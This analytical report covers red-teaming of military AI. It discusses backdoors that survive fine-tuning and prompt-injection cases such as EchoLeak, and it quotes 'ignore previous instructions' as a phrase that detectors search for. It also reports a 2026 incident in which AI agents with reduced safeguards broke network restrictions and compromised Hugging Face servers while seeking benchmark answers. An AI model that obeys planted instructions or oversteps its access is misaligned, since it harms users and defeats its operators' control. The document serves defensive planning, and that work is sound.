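Few developers train a large model from scratch. They usually download a base model, whose weights someone else has published, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on their own examples. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a base model and publish it. The model performs well, so a contractor downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data. If the backdoor survives fine-tuning, the attacker only has to present the trigger in the field. Unlike the malicious model files that take over an engineer's computer, this model contains no harmful code, because the backdoor is in its weights.

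The attacker must control a model that the contractor chooses, which may be easier than it sounds. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), third parties routinely compress, repackage and republish open models, so an attacker can offer a convenient copy of a well-known one. The same study describes a backdoor in the chat template, the part of a model package that formats a conversation before the model reads it. An attacker can change the template without training the model or altering its weights.

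Fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 2 percent of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with more than 90 percent of harmful requests that included the trigger. A round of clean training on human preferences disabled the backdoor.

Other backdoors lasted longer. The one in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) has an unusual trigger, the length of the input. After researchers fine-tuned the backdoored model to sort news stories, a task unrelated to the attack, it still leaked its confidential instructions about 40 percent of the time. It sorted 91.55 percent of the stories correctly, against 91.68 percent for a model without the backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a backdoor also persisted through fine-tuning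 on clean data. To plant it, the researchers had poisoned a quarter or half of the original training examples. An outsider could hardly poison that much of somebody else's data, but an attacker who trains the base model can poison any share of it.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened or rerouted others and left some intact. How the attacker planted them may partly explain the difference. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors that come from poisoned data, while those made by editing the weights directly are more durable. An attacker who publishes the base model can edit its weights before release and so plant the more durable kind.

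An attacker can also prepare for the fine-tuning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied models that developers turn into software-writing agents. They found that a backdoor's initial strength may help it survive, as may the compatibility of its gradients with those of the developer's training. They used this finding to refine a backdoored model before release. An attacker could compute these gradients on a private copy of the model, without access to anything belonging to the contractor.

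Nearly all of these experiments used language models, but researchers first studied inherited backdoors in image classifiers, so the drone contractor can't assume that its detector is immune. It also can't rely on conventional tests, because a backdoored model can pass both a signature check and a scan for malicious code.

A specialist can compare the weights with a trusted copy of the original. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some small edits remained visible in such a comparison, but doesn't claim that every edit would. The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor planted by the original publisher. Searching for triggers is difficult because the testers don't know what to look for, and finding none proves little. A red team can learn more by planting its own backdoor in a test copy of the base model, then checking whether the contractor's fine-tuning removes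 it and whether the acceptance tests catch it.

### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives the user's request and any documents it reads as a single stretch of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and information. A sentence in a document can therefore work as a command, which makes prompt injection possible.

The best-documented case is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a worker's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. An outsider sent the worker an email whose instructions looked like an ordinary business request. When the worker later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image. The worker's software then requested the image automatically,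 which delivered the details to the outsider without the worker clicking on anything.

The company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by May. The exploit was demonstrated against a real product, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so the paper's subtitle goes a little far in calling it "real-world". The flaw was still serious. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5.

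The attacker had to control only the text of one email, but the worker also had to ask Copilot a relevant question. A penetration tester would have seen a mail server accept a message without malware, and an assistant open files that the worker could already open. But an experienced web tester might well have noticed the other half of the attack, in which the software sent data to an outside address by automatically requesting an image. Blocking such requests would have stopped this leak without anyone having to study the model.

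In a related demonstration called ShadowLeak, researchers hid instructions in an email that ChatGPT's research agent read. The stolen data left from the agent's servers rather than the victim's computer, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the theft in its own logs.

A test specific to machine learning also measures how often the assistant obeys instructions in hostile documents. The red team writes these documents in many wordings, puts them where the assistant will find them, and records what the assistant does and which files and tools it can reach. A fixed list of known attacks isn't enough. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advises testers to keep adapting, because red teams find new attacks that work on systems that resist the old ones.

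### How often hidden instructions work

People already use the method outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. An earlier article, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

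The largest count suggests that most attempts are crude and fail. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogs of internet servers, and confirmed 15,387 hidden or visible instructions to AI systems. Site operators had written about four-fifths of those in the main web sample, and a common aim was to stop AI programs from using the site's content, so many were not attacks in a military sense. When 13 models were given such pages, they followed the instructions at most 8 percent of the time. That fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the models were given the page's structure as well as its text.

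These rates probably understate what a careful enemy could achieve. The researchers searched for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they mostly found clumsy attempts. The Copilot email avoided such phrases because Microsoft had a filter for them.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants in a public contest made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model is easy to hijack, and the models differed sharply in how often they failed. Attacks that beat the robust models were likely to work on weaker ones too, which is the more useful finding for a military planner. An enemy who can't query a headquarters' assistant could practice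 on a robust commercial model and hope that the attack transfers.

Evidence from military services shows how many people use language models but provides little information on how well the models resist attacks. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for these models, had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In August the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT. Staff may use it with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing beforehand, but there appear to be no public results from a test with hidden instructions.

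The Pentagon has published a little about an earlier trial of three language models for summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. MeriTalk reports that more than 200 clinicians and analysts produced over 800 findings. The findings include both security weaknesses and biases, so the total doesn't show how many an enemy could exploit. In November 2025, current and former officers told Defense News that they expected adversaries to use prompt injection, but the article described no such attack on a military system.

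### How far ordinary precautions help

People who favor testing networks can answer that a well-run organization would stop many of these attacks without hiring specialists, for example by using checksums to catch poisoned downloads. Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset makers publish a checksum for every image so that users can reject any that have changed. The makers of six of the ten datasets did so. Three datasets released after the paper did not include checksums, perhaps because the method discards usable images. Websites often resize or re-encode images for harmless reasons, and a strict check would reject all of the about 175 million images in LAION-400M that had changed within months of its release.

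Checksums also don't help against a document that was malicious from the start or footage of a truck with a yellow square. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order or waiting until trusted editors have had time to remove bad edits. A contractor could hold back new footage until analysts have checked it for odd markings that recur on one kind of vehicle.

An officer who has to approve every outgoing email could stop an assistant from sending files to a stranger. Reviewing a summary is much harder, because the reader can't see what the assistant left out. An enemy who expects a headquarters to feed captured documents to a language model could hide a line telling the model not to mention a certain bridge. To notice the omission, the officer would have to read the originals, which is the work the model was meant to save. Even then the officer might miss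 the line, because documents can contain text that human readers can't see. About 70 percent of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a web page that browsers don't display.

Limiting what an assistant may do is probably the best single precaution, and it doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. Smith and Ingram recommend limiting all automation in AI agents. Defense News reports that the US Army has spent at least $11 million on Ask Sage, a tool that restricts which Army data a language model can reach. Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli military cyber unit, compared a hijacked model in such a system to a spy locked in one room. Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the Copilot attack to existing federal security controls, including limits on privileges and on where data may flow, so a conventional security team already has the terms it needs to check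 for many of these weaknesses.

But permissions mainly limit theft and unwanted actions. The model that omits the bridge needs permission only to read the document and write the summary. A segregated network would stop a leak like the one from Copilot, but it would not prevent the omission, which doesn't require any data to leave the network.

### Cheap and expensive techniques under one name

Most of these attacks support the observation that real attackers don't compute gradients. An attacker can buy an expired domain, publish 250 documents that end in gibberish, edit a chat template or write a misleading email without computing any. Designing a roof panel that fools a detector from many angles takes specialist work, and building a backdoor that outlasts a contractor's fine-tuning may too. The term "adversarial machine learning" covers both the simple attacks and the specialist ones, so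 evidence that attackers avoid the specialist ones doesn't show that they will break into servers instead.

This supports having red teams test the AI itself, but not spending the time on gradient calculations in a laboratory. Practitioners can still class some of the same cases as cyber threats. Smith and Ingram, for instance, discuss the Copilot flaw in a survey of cyber threats, which they distinguish from adversarial AI. Whichever label is right, a planner has to make sure that someone on the team writes the hostile document, because a network test won't normally include it.

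The argument is much stronger for the headquarters than for the drone team, whose detector doesn't read text. The detector is plausibly exposed to poisoned footage and inherited backdoors, but the evidence comes from laboratory work, mostly with language models. The team would have to test its own detector to find out how serious the exposure is.

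## What each route costs an attacker

An enemy who wants to hide a tank from a drone could print an adversarial pattern on a panel, break into the contractor's network or park under some trees. Apruzzese and colleagues expect a real attacker to pick the option that takes the fewest resources, which include skilled people and time as well as money. Skilled people are scarce, even for a state. Getting into a network may take months, and a method is useless if it isn't ready until after the offensive. A failed attempt can also expose the attacker, and a method that rarely works uses a lot of resources overall, even if each attempt takes few.

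### Cost per success

The simplest way to combine an attack's cost with its chance of success is to divide the cost by the chance. The numbers below are invented, and a unit of cost could be a day of skilled work or a sum of money.

| Route (invented numbers) | Cost of one attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed panel on the tank | 40 | 10% | 400 |
| Intrusion, ordinary network | 100 | 50% | 200 |
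| Intrusion, segregated network | 100 | 10% | 1,000 |

If an attempt costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so a success costs $C/p$. Intrusion costs half as much as the panel until the contractor moves to a segregated network, which makes it two and a half times as expensive. The two routes cost the same when an intrusion has a 25 percent chance of success, so a planner who trusts the other figures only has to judge whether the real chance is above or below that.

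The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can keep trying, but these assumptions are often wrong. If the 10 percent means that one pattern in ten fools this detector, then putting a failed pattern on ten more tanks achieves nothing. A commander may also get only one attempt. A camouflage net that costs 10 units and works 10 percent of the time would cost 100 units per success, less than anything in the table, but a commander with one launcher to hide on one night would probably still prefer the intrusion, which has a 50 percent chance of working.

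Both routes also risk discovery. Zhang and colleagues write that an adversarial attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining a model against a known example is easy. A panel that fools the model is hard to discover, but when one fails, an analyst may see a tank with a strange pattern on its roof and send the picture for retraining. An intruder can leave traces whether or not the intrusion succeeds.

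A planner can account for discovery by adding its expected cost to each attempt. If discovery would cost the intruder another 200 units in lost tools and access, and the risk of discovery is 60 percent, an attempt on the ordinary network costs $100 + 0.6 \times 200 = 220$ units. A success then costs 440, slightly more than the panel.

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily take more effort to attack. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, scored each change a criminal could make to a phishing page by the effort it requires. A change that could be made within a day scored one unit, and one that takes weeks, such as building up traffic to the site, scored four. Four types of classifier were all accurate on unaltered pages, yet the median effort needed to evade each was only 2 units. More than 80 percent of the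 lowest-effort successful evasions relied on three features that are easy to change.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that no classifier can raise the minimum cost of evasion while the lowest-cost changes still work. This is close to true by definition, and the researchers chose the costs themselves, but it is still a useful warning for the drone's owner. If the detector recognizes tanks mainly by their gun barrels, a crew can fool it by throwing a sheet over the barrel, and a larger model that also relies on barrels will be just as easy to fool.

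### What an intruder does after getting in

An intruder in the defender's network could subtly alter the pixels that reach the AI and stay hidden, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the same intruder could launch more destructive attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) makes a similar point about hospitals. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis would need much less effort to alter the medical record than to alter a scan so that a model misreads it.

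By the same reasoning, an intruder who can change frames before they reach the drone's detector might find it easier to delete the reports the detector sends out. The one advantage of changing the frames is that the detector's log would record a normal run with no detections, whereas a deleted report might leave a mismatch between the aircraft's records and the ground station's.

Smith and Ingram argue that attackers are shifting from goals such as taking over accounts and spreading through a network to manipulating what an AI system puts out. The real attacks in their survey mostly had the older goals, so their argument is better read as a forecast. Whether it comes true depends on what each kind of attack is worth to an enemy:

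| What the intruder does | Military value | Chance that the owner notices |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts the detectors down | High for a short time, especially during an offensive | Almost certain |
| Steals the model | None at first, but helps with later attacks | Low, because the model keeps working |
| Quietly makes the model worse | Grows for as long as operators trust the detector | Low in daily use, higher if the owner checks the file or retests the model |

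Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the drones fly over 20 tanks a day. A three-day shutdown hides 60 sightings. A quiet change that makes the detector miss one tank in five hides 120 in a month. During the shutdown, the owner knows that the detectors are down and can have analysts watch the video. The owner can't make up for misses it doesn't know about, so each of the 120 probably does more harm. But the shutdown might come during the three days when the enemy moves its armor to the front.

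Quiet changes also have drawbacks for the attacker, who can't easily tell whether the altered model is in use or how many tanks it misses. A signature check may reject the altered weights, or the next routine update may replace them.

Theft avoids most of these problems, and it can lower the cost of hiding a tank with the panel. If the stolen weights raised the panel's chance of working from 10 to 40 percent, each hidden tank would cost 100 units instead of 400. A theft that cost 200 units would then save more than it cost with the first hidden tank. The gain could be much smaller, as it was in RAND's experiment with tiny pictures, and it shrinks as the owner retrains the model. Before a war, an enemy would probably prefer theft and quiet changes. A shutdown makes more sense on the first day of an attack, when the enemy no longer needs to stay hidden.

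### How AI has changed the cost of intrusion

Skilled labor used to account for much of the cost of an intrusion, but AI has started to replace it. Some of the best evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built its hardest range, Zero Energy, to resemble the network of a company doing sensitive research, and did not deliberately plant an attack route in it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

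The models started with a computer on the network but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models tested hypotheses about the protected services and built or repaired their own tools, work that an attacker would otherwise need an expert to do.

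A real break-in would probably cost more than $168. The range had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alerts. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected machines without first taking over the outer ones.

Zorz also notes that the network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A contractor's segregated network may well lack them too, so in that respect the range could resemble a military target more than an ordinary office. But the models started with a connection to the network, which a segregated network denies to outsiders. The test shows that AI can make the work after entry very cheap. It did not measure the cost of getting a connection or the chance of success against active defenders.

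AI models have quickly become better at cyberattacks. In April 2026, AISI said only that the best model it had tested could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares how well GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

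*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes an incident outside test ranges. In July 2026, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards used previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions and compromised servers at Hugging Face while looking for answers to a benchmark. Such agents can therefore reach an AI developer's suppliers without being directed to attack.

An attacker may not need the best model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only one of the 18, Claude Mythos, completed a break-in on a live network. A cheap harness, the software that gives a model its tools, then closed the gap. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one long test on an easier range cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 performed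 about as well as Opus 4.5. These costs are per test, so the cheapest model to test may not be the cheapest per success if it fails more often.

Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and run them privately, so an attacker who uses them doesn't depend on a company that might notice and cut off access. The Decoder reports that such models trail the leading ones by about seven months on that range. AISI warns that its earlier measurements of the gap don't show whether downloadable models will match the most recent advances.

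RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money by exploiting the progress a different model had already made in a target system. This affects the cost formula because attempts again aren't independent, but here the dependence helps the attacker. If a contractor only partly cleans up after an intrusion, the next one is cheaper.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. But *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that the growing cost of running the most capable AI could help attackers more, since defenders have to protect many systems and an attacker needs to succeed only once. Both sides can easily afford a single test at $168 a run, but protecting a large network could require many.

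### AI agents that design adversarial attacks

AI can also do some of the mathematics in an adversarial attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to alter pictures so that 75 image classifiers would mislabel them. Each classifier had a defense that was built to resist such pictures, and the agent received the defense's code. An agent succeeded against a classifier if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

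The benchmark contains 24 defenses rewritten as clear exercises and 51 in their original, often messy research code. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the exercises but only 13 percent of the originals. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 54 and 21 percent. Attacks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost an average of $0.51 per defense, so at a 13 percent success rate, each broken original cost about $4.

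The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 original defenses to run in a usable form, then calculated gradients for 22 of them. The one-step Fast Gradient Sign Method worked on 13, and repeated steps broke 11. Most failures came before the attack, in software work that AI models have since become much better at. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, which might give some brief protection to a military system with equally old code.

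The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that the best combination of agents broke 37 percent of the originals and 87 percent of the exercises. Those results are from 2025, and today's agents would probably do considerably better. *Claudini* (2026) describes an agent that devised new algorithms for attacking language models. These algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

These agents had the target's code and could alter image files directly. An enemy who wants to fool a drone has to obtain its detector or build a substitute, print a panel, test it from various angles and put it on a tank. AI can shorten the design work and perhaps some of the testing, through simulation, but it can't carry out the field tests. It saves more work in attacks on a headquarters' language model, because these need only text. The cost of these attacks also depends heavily on which model the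 owner chose. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that defeating the safeguards of leading models costs from less than $300 to more than $14,000.

### Which cost has fallen faster

The evidence suggests that the cost of intrusion has fallen faster than that of physical deception, at least for the work an intruder does after reaching a network. In 2026, AI went from taking over a weakly defended practice network to taking over a hardened one within eight months. No comparable test shows a similar fall in the cost of hiding a vehicle from a drone. But the comparison is uneven, because AISI measures intrusion regularly while nobody seems to publish the cost of field deception.

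An enemy still may not choose intrusion, because AI could also make the panel cheaper. Suppose that 80 of the intruder's 100 units paid for skilled work, and AI cuts that part by three-quarters. An intrusion attempt then costs 40 units. A successful intrusion costs 80 units on the ordinary network and 400 on the segregated one, where it now matches the panel's original cost per success. But if designing the pattern took 10 of the panel's 40 units, and AI cuts those by three-quarters as well, an attempt with the panel costs 32.5 units and a success 325. The panel is then still the cheaper way to attack a contractor with a segregated network, but the difference has shrunk from 600 units to 75.

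An AI agent that breaks into a network and steals the detector gives another agent the code and weights it needs to compute an adversarial pattern. Easier intrusion could therefore lead to more adversarial attacks as well as more sabotage of servers. This weakens the argument that a red team can ignore the model because enemies can now break into the network easily.

### Whether military models need to be robust

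An owner can try to make adversarial attacks harder by training a robust model, one that adversarial inputs rarely fool. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need one yet. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If attacks are rare, those extra mistakes may do more harm than the attacks would.

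They set out a break-even condition, which assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model handles adversarial inputs as well as any others. Leaving out training costs and solving for the loss of accuracy gives

$$z = \frac{k\,p\,A}{1 - p + k\,p}$$

where $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ now stands for the share of inputs that are adversarial, $k$ is how many times as much harm an adversarial error does as an ordinary one, and $z$ is the accuracy the owner can afford to give up. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate, 1 percent of inputs are adversarial and all errors cost the same. The robust model then has to be at least 94.05 percent accurate, which leaves less than one percentage point to spare.

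A military owner may get a very different answer because some errors do much more harm than others. If missing a disguised air-defense launcher does 10 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the owner can give up almost 9 points of accuracy. At 100 times the harm, the figure is about 48 points. Training costs may also matter less. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at $40 to $100,000, and a detector small enough for a drone is probably toward the lower end. If ordinary training costs $40, a thousandfold increase would bring it to only $40,000.

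The share of adversarial inputs is much harder to estimate. The paper sensibly recommends checking a random sample of a model's predictions, which gives an upper bound on how common attacks are. If analysts check 300 random frames and find no attack, the owner can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of frames contain one, assuming the analysts would recognize it. But a peacetime sample can't show what an enemy will do in war, which depends partly on how hard the defender has made other routes.

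The paper's risk ratings are judgments, not measurements. It considers white-box attacks impractical for most companies because an attacker with that much access usually has easier options. The exceptions are cases where a break-in has already exposed the model or where customers receive the product. For example, researchers reverse-engineered a commercially available antivirus program and found text they could add to malicious files to make them look harmless. An enemy who captures a drone could study it in much the same way.

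Raff and colleagues also rate poisoning as unrealistic, which now looks too dismissive. They reason that an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. The later experiment with 250 poisoned documents weakens that argument, at least for language models.

Raff and colleagues treat military use as an exception. They say governments face a special risk because their adversaries are states that can pursue many kinds of attack at once. They also expect that if an owner improves only standard security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest route. This happens in the invented example when the contractor segregates its network.

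Even so, a robust model isn't the best remedy for every military system. Robust training often prepares a model for small changes to pixels, which an enemy would usually need an intrusion to make. It may do little against a large panel or a good decoy. Raff and colleagues also recommend changing a model often enough that an attack goes out of date before the enemy can use it much. For the drone, frequent retraining could waste the effort an enemy put into designing a panel, provided the contractor can retrain without letting poisoned footage in.

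## Dividing a red team's hours

An attacker needs only one route that works and will prefer the one that takes the fewest resources per success. A red team wants to find as many serious weaknesses as possible, preferably ones the owner doesn't know about and can do something about. Even a team that knows the attacker's preferred route has reason to examine others, because the attacker will try another once the owner closes the first.

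No public source appears to specify how many hours a defense red team should spend on intrusion and how many on the model. But published advice covers where to start, and a simple calculation can help with the rest.

### From a mission failure to a test plan

Planning should start with the military failure the system's owner most wants to prevent. Microsoft's red team begins with the harm an attack could do and works backward to the ways an adversary could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from attack techniques.

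*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a six-step procedure that also begins with the system's purpose. It rejects goals like "the model should be reliable" as too vague to test. In one of its better examples, an assistant that sorts alerts for security analysts must not downgrade or close a high-severity incident unless an analyst confirms the decision.

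For the drone, the failure might be that the detector reports no vehicle when a tank stays in clear view for ten seconds, in daylight and with the drone at its usual height. This definition excludes a panel that makes the detector call a tank a truck, because an analyst would still get an alert. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also count an error only if an attacker could feasibly cause it, so a tank missed in fog is left to the developers.

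The team then lists the routes to that failure and what each one requires:

| Route to a missed tank | Break-in | Copy of the model | Contractor's acceptance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed panel on the roof | Not needed | Helpful | Not involved |
| Marked trucks driven under the drone to poison later training | Not needed | Not needed | Retrained model has to pass |
| False labels entered through a labeler's account | Needed | Not needed | Retrained model has to pass |
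| Backdoor in a public model that the contractor adopts | Not needed | Not needed | Finished model has to pass |
| Altered file swapped for the real model | Needed | Needed | Altered model has to pass, unless the swap comes later |

Most of these routes require getting a bad model through the contractor's acceptance tests, so those tests are a good place to begin. The red team could give the contractor's testers a detector that it has altered to ignore vehicles with a yellow square on the roof. This takes perhaps a few days and requires no break-in or aircraft, though the team must make sure that the altered copy can't reach a drone. If the testers accept it, the owner learns about a weakness that several routes share before anyone has spent a week trying to get into a labeling account. If they reject it, the team can give more time to the panel and to swaps made after the tests.

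Other quick tests come next. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that cyber red teams deal with easy flaws first because attackers do the same. The planner should also cross out tests that the system can't fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions encoded in base64, which writes data as a string of ordinary characters. A small language model may be unable to read such instructions, so testing it with them would probably waste time. The planner can likewise skip testing whether a tank detector obeys hidden text.

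This order favors quick tests, so the team has to set aside time at the start for slow ones that only a machine-learning specialist could do, such as designing a panel that works from many angles or a backdoor that outlasts the contractor's fine-tuning. Otherwise the intrusion testers will probably use up the time, because a large network nearly always has another server to try. A team is also unlikely to find these failures by luck. Some attacks on AI may take machine-learning expertise even to detect, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of researchers, practitioners, lawyers and officials.

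### Intrusion first, the model first, or one mixed team

Microsoft's early experience gives planners a reason to test intrusion first. After a red-team engagement on systems that rely on machine learning, Anderson (2021) reported in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* that access control and permissions were still the most significant protection. Anderson later helped write the paper on real attackers and gradients, so the two aren't independent opinions. Intrusion testers also have better tools, which Sinha and colleagues describe as mature and widely used, while the tools for AI red teaming are largely research code that often gets no regular maintenance. An hour of intrusion testing may therefore produce more findings than an hour of AI red teaming.

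A red team may spend its first hours repeating earlier tests. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), requires cyber testing before every decision to authorize a system. A recently authorized system should therefore already have an assessment that the red team can read.

The best reason to test the model first is that its flaws are hard to fix. Programmers can often repair ordinary software with a small code change. According to Musser and colleagues, repairing a model may require expensive retraining, which can make it worse at its normal work, and sometimes no repair is feasible. An owner who learns early that a panel defeats the detector can still add a second sensor to the design. The argument for testing the model first is much weaker once the drones are in service.

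Specialists left to themselves may also test attacks that no enemy could carry out. Musser and colleagues complain that much research assumes an attacker who can change individual pixels. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, a group from the US Army, the NSA and the Pentagon's AI center, made a related criticism of research on defenses in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020). They wrote that it mostly looked at the model and neglected the rest of the pipeline.

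Most published advice favors one mixed team. Sinha and colleagues, whose work the Pentagon funded, argue that attackers exploit the weakest link, whether it is AI or ordinary software, so a team that tests only one isn't emulating an adversary. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also call for teams with several kinds of expertise. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* advises evaluators to build on four decades of software testing. DARPA's SABER program is building a mixed team too.

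Nobody seems to have tested these arguments by setting a mixed team and two separate ones against the same system and comparing the results. Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view that AI and ordinary software differ in kind, so each needs its own red team, and that forcing cybersecurity's habits on AI testing could hold it back. They answer that real attackers ignore the distinction. That is a good reason to plan the two kinds of test together, but it doesn't show that the same people can do both. Musser and colleagues warn organizations against repurposing existing security teams without giving them more training and resources. A short course on AI would not be enough to turn intrusion testers into a mixed team.

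Microsoft's team has changed its mix of work over time. It grew out of the company's existing red teams and began in 2018 by looking for ordinary vulnerabilities and trying evasion attacks on the models of that period. As the products changed, it added automated tools and brought in outside experts to judge results that its own staff couldn't, such as those in medicine. A red team testing a drone might similarly need an intelligence analyst to judge whether a vehicle the drone missed would have mattered. The Department of War requires cyber testers to be independent of the developers and, for some work, formally qualified.

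A mixed team looks like the best default for military AI, provided it includes at least one specialist in cyber intrusion and one in adversarial machine learning. The team still has to decide how to divide its time.

### An example with 500 hours

Suppose a mixed team has 500 hours. A serious finding is a demonstrated weakness that would let an enemy cause the stated failure or complete a main step toward it. Machine-learning (ML) tests here include all tests of how the model learns or responds to inputs, from printed panels to hostile documents. With invented numbers, the findings from $h$ hours of intrusion testing and of ML testing are

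$$I(h) = 6\left(1 - e^{-h/200}\right), \qquad M(h) = 3\left(1 - e^{-h/150}\right)$$

The system has six serious weaknesses that intrusion testers could find and three that ML specialists could find. Testers find the easy ones first, so each hour adds less than the one before. The first 200 hours of intrusion testing produce 3.8 findings on average, and the next 200 produce only 1.4.

The marginal return is what one more hour would add:

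$$I'(h) = 0.03\,e^{-h/200}, \qquad M'(h) = 0.02\,e^{-h/150}$$

At the start, intrusion testing produces a finding every 33 hours and ML testing one every 50, so the team should begin with intrusion. After 81 hours, the return from intrusion has fallen to 0.02 findings an hour, and the first hour of ML testing is now worth just as much. From then on, the team gets the most findings by keeping the two returns equal. If they differed, it could gain by moving an hour from the lower to the higher. For 500 hours, this means

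$$0.03\,e^{-h/200} = 0.02\,e^{-(500-h)/150}$$

which gives about 320 hours for intrusion and 180 for ML tests. If each ML finding matters three times as much as an intrusion finding, the right-hand side triples and the split becomes about 226 and 274.

| Intrusion hours | ML hours | Serious findings | Total value if ML findings count triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 320 | 180 | 6.9 | 11.1 |
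| 250 | 250 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| 226 | 274 | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| 0 | 500 | 2.9 | 8.7 |

Intrusion is the larger threat in this example, since it involves twice as many weaknesses and they are quicker to find at first. But a team that spends all 500 of its hours on intrusion finds 1.4 fewer weaknesses than it could by splitting its time. By the end, it is finding weaknesses at a rate of one every 400 hours, when it could have found them at a rate of one every 50 hours in the early stages of ML testing. A team with only 80 hours, however, should spend them all on intrusion.

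An even split does nearly as well as the best split in both columns. So a planner who has no good estimates, or whose colleagues can't agree on how much an ML finding matters, would lose little here by starting with an even split.

The team should still discuss the weights before the test, when nobody has findings to defend. Sinha and colleagues recommend weighing the harm from each weakness against the likelihood that someone will exploit it, and the Department of War sets priorities by the risk to the mission. What the owner can do with the result also matters. Finding a panel that nobody can train the detector to resist is still valuable if commanders can respond by flying lower or having analysts watch the video, but much less valuable if they can't change anything.

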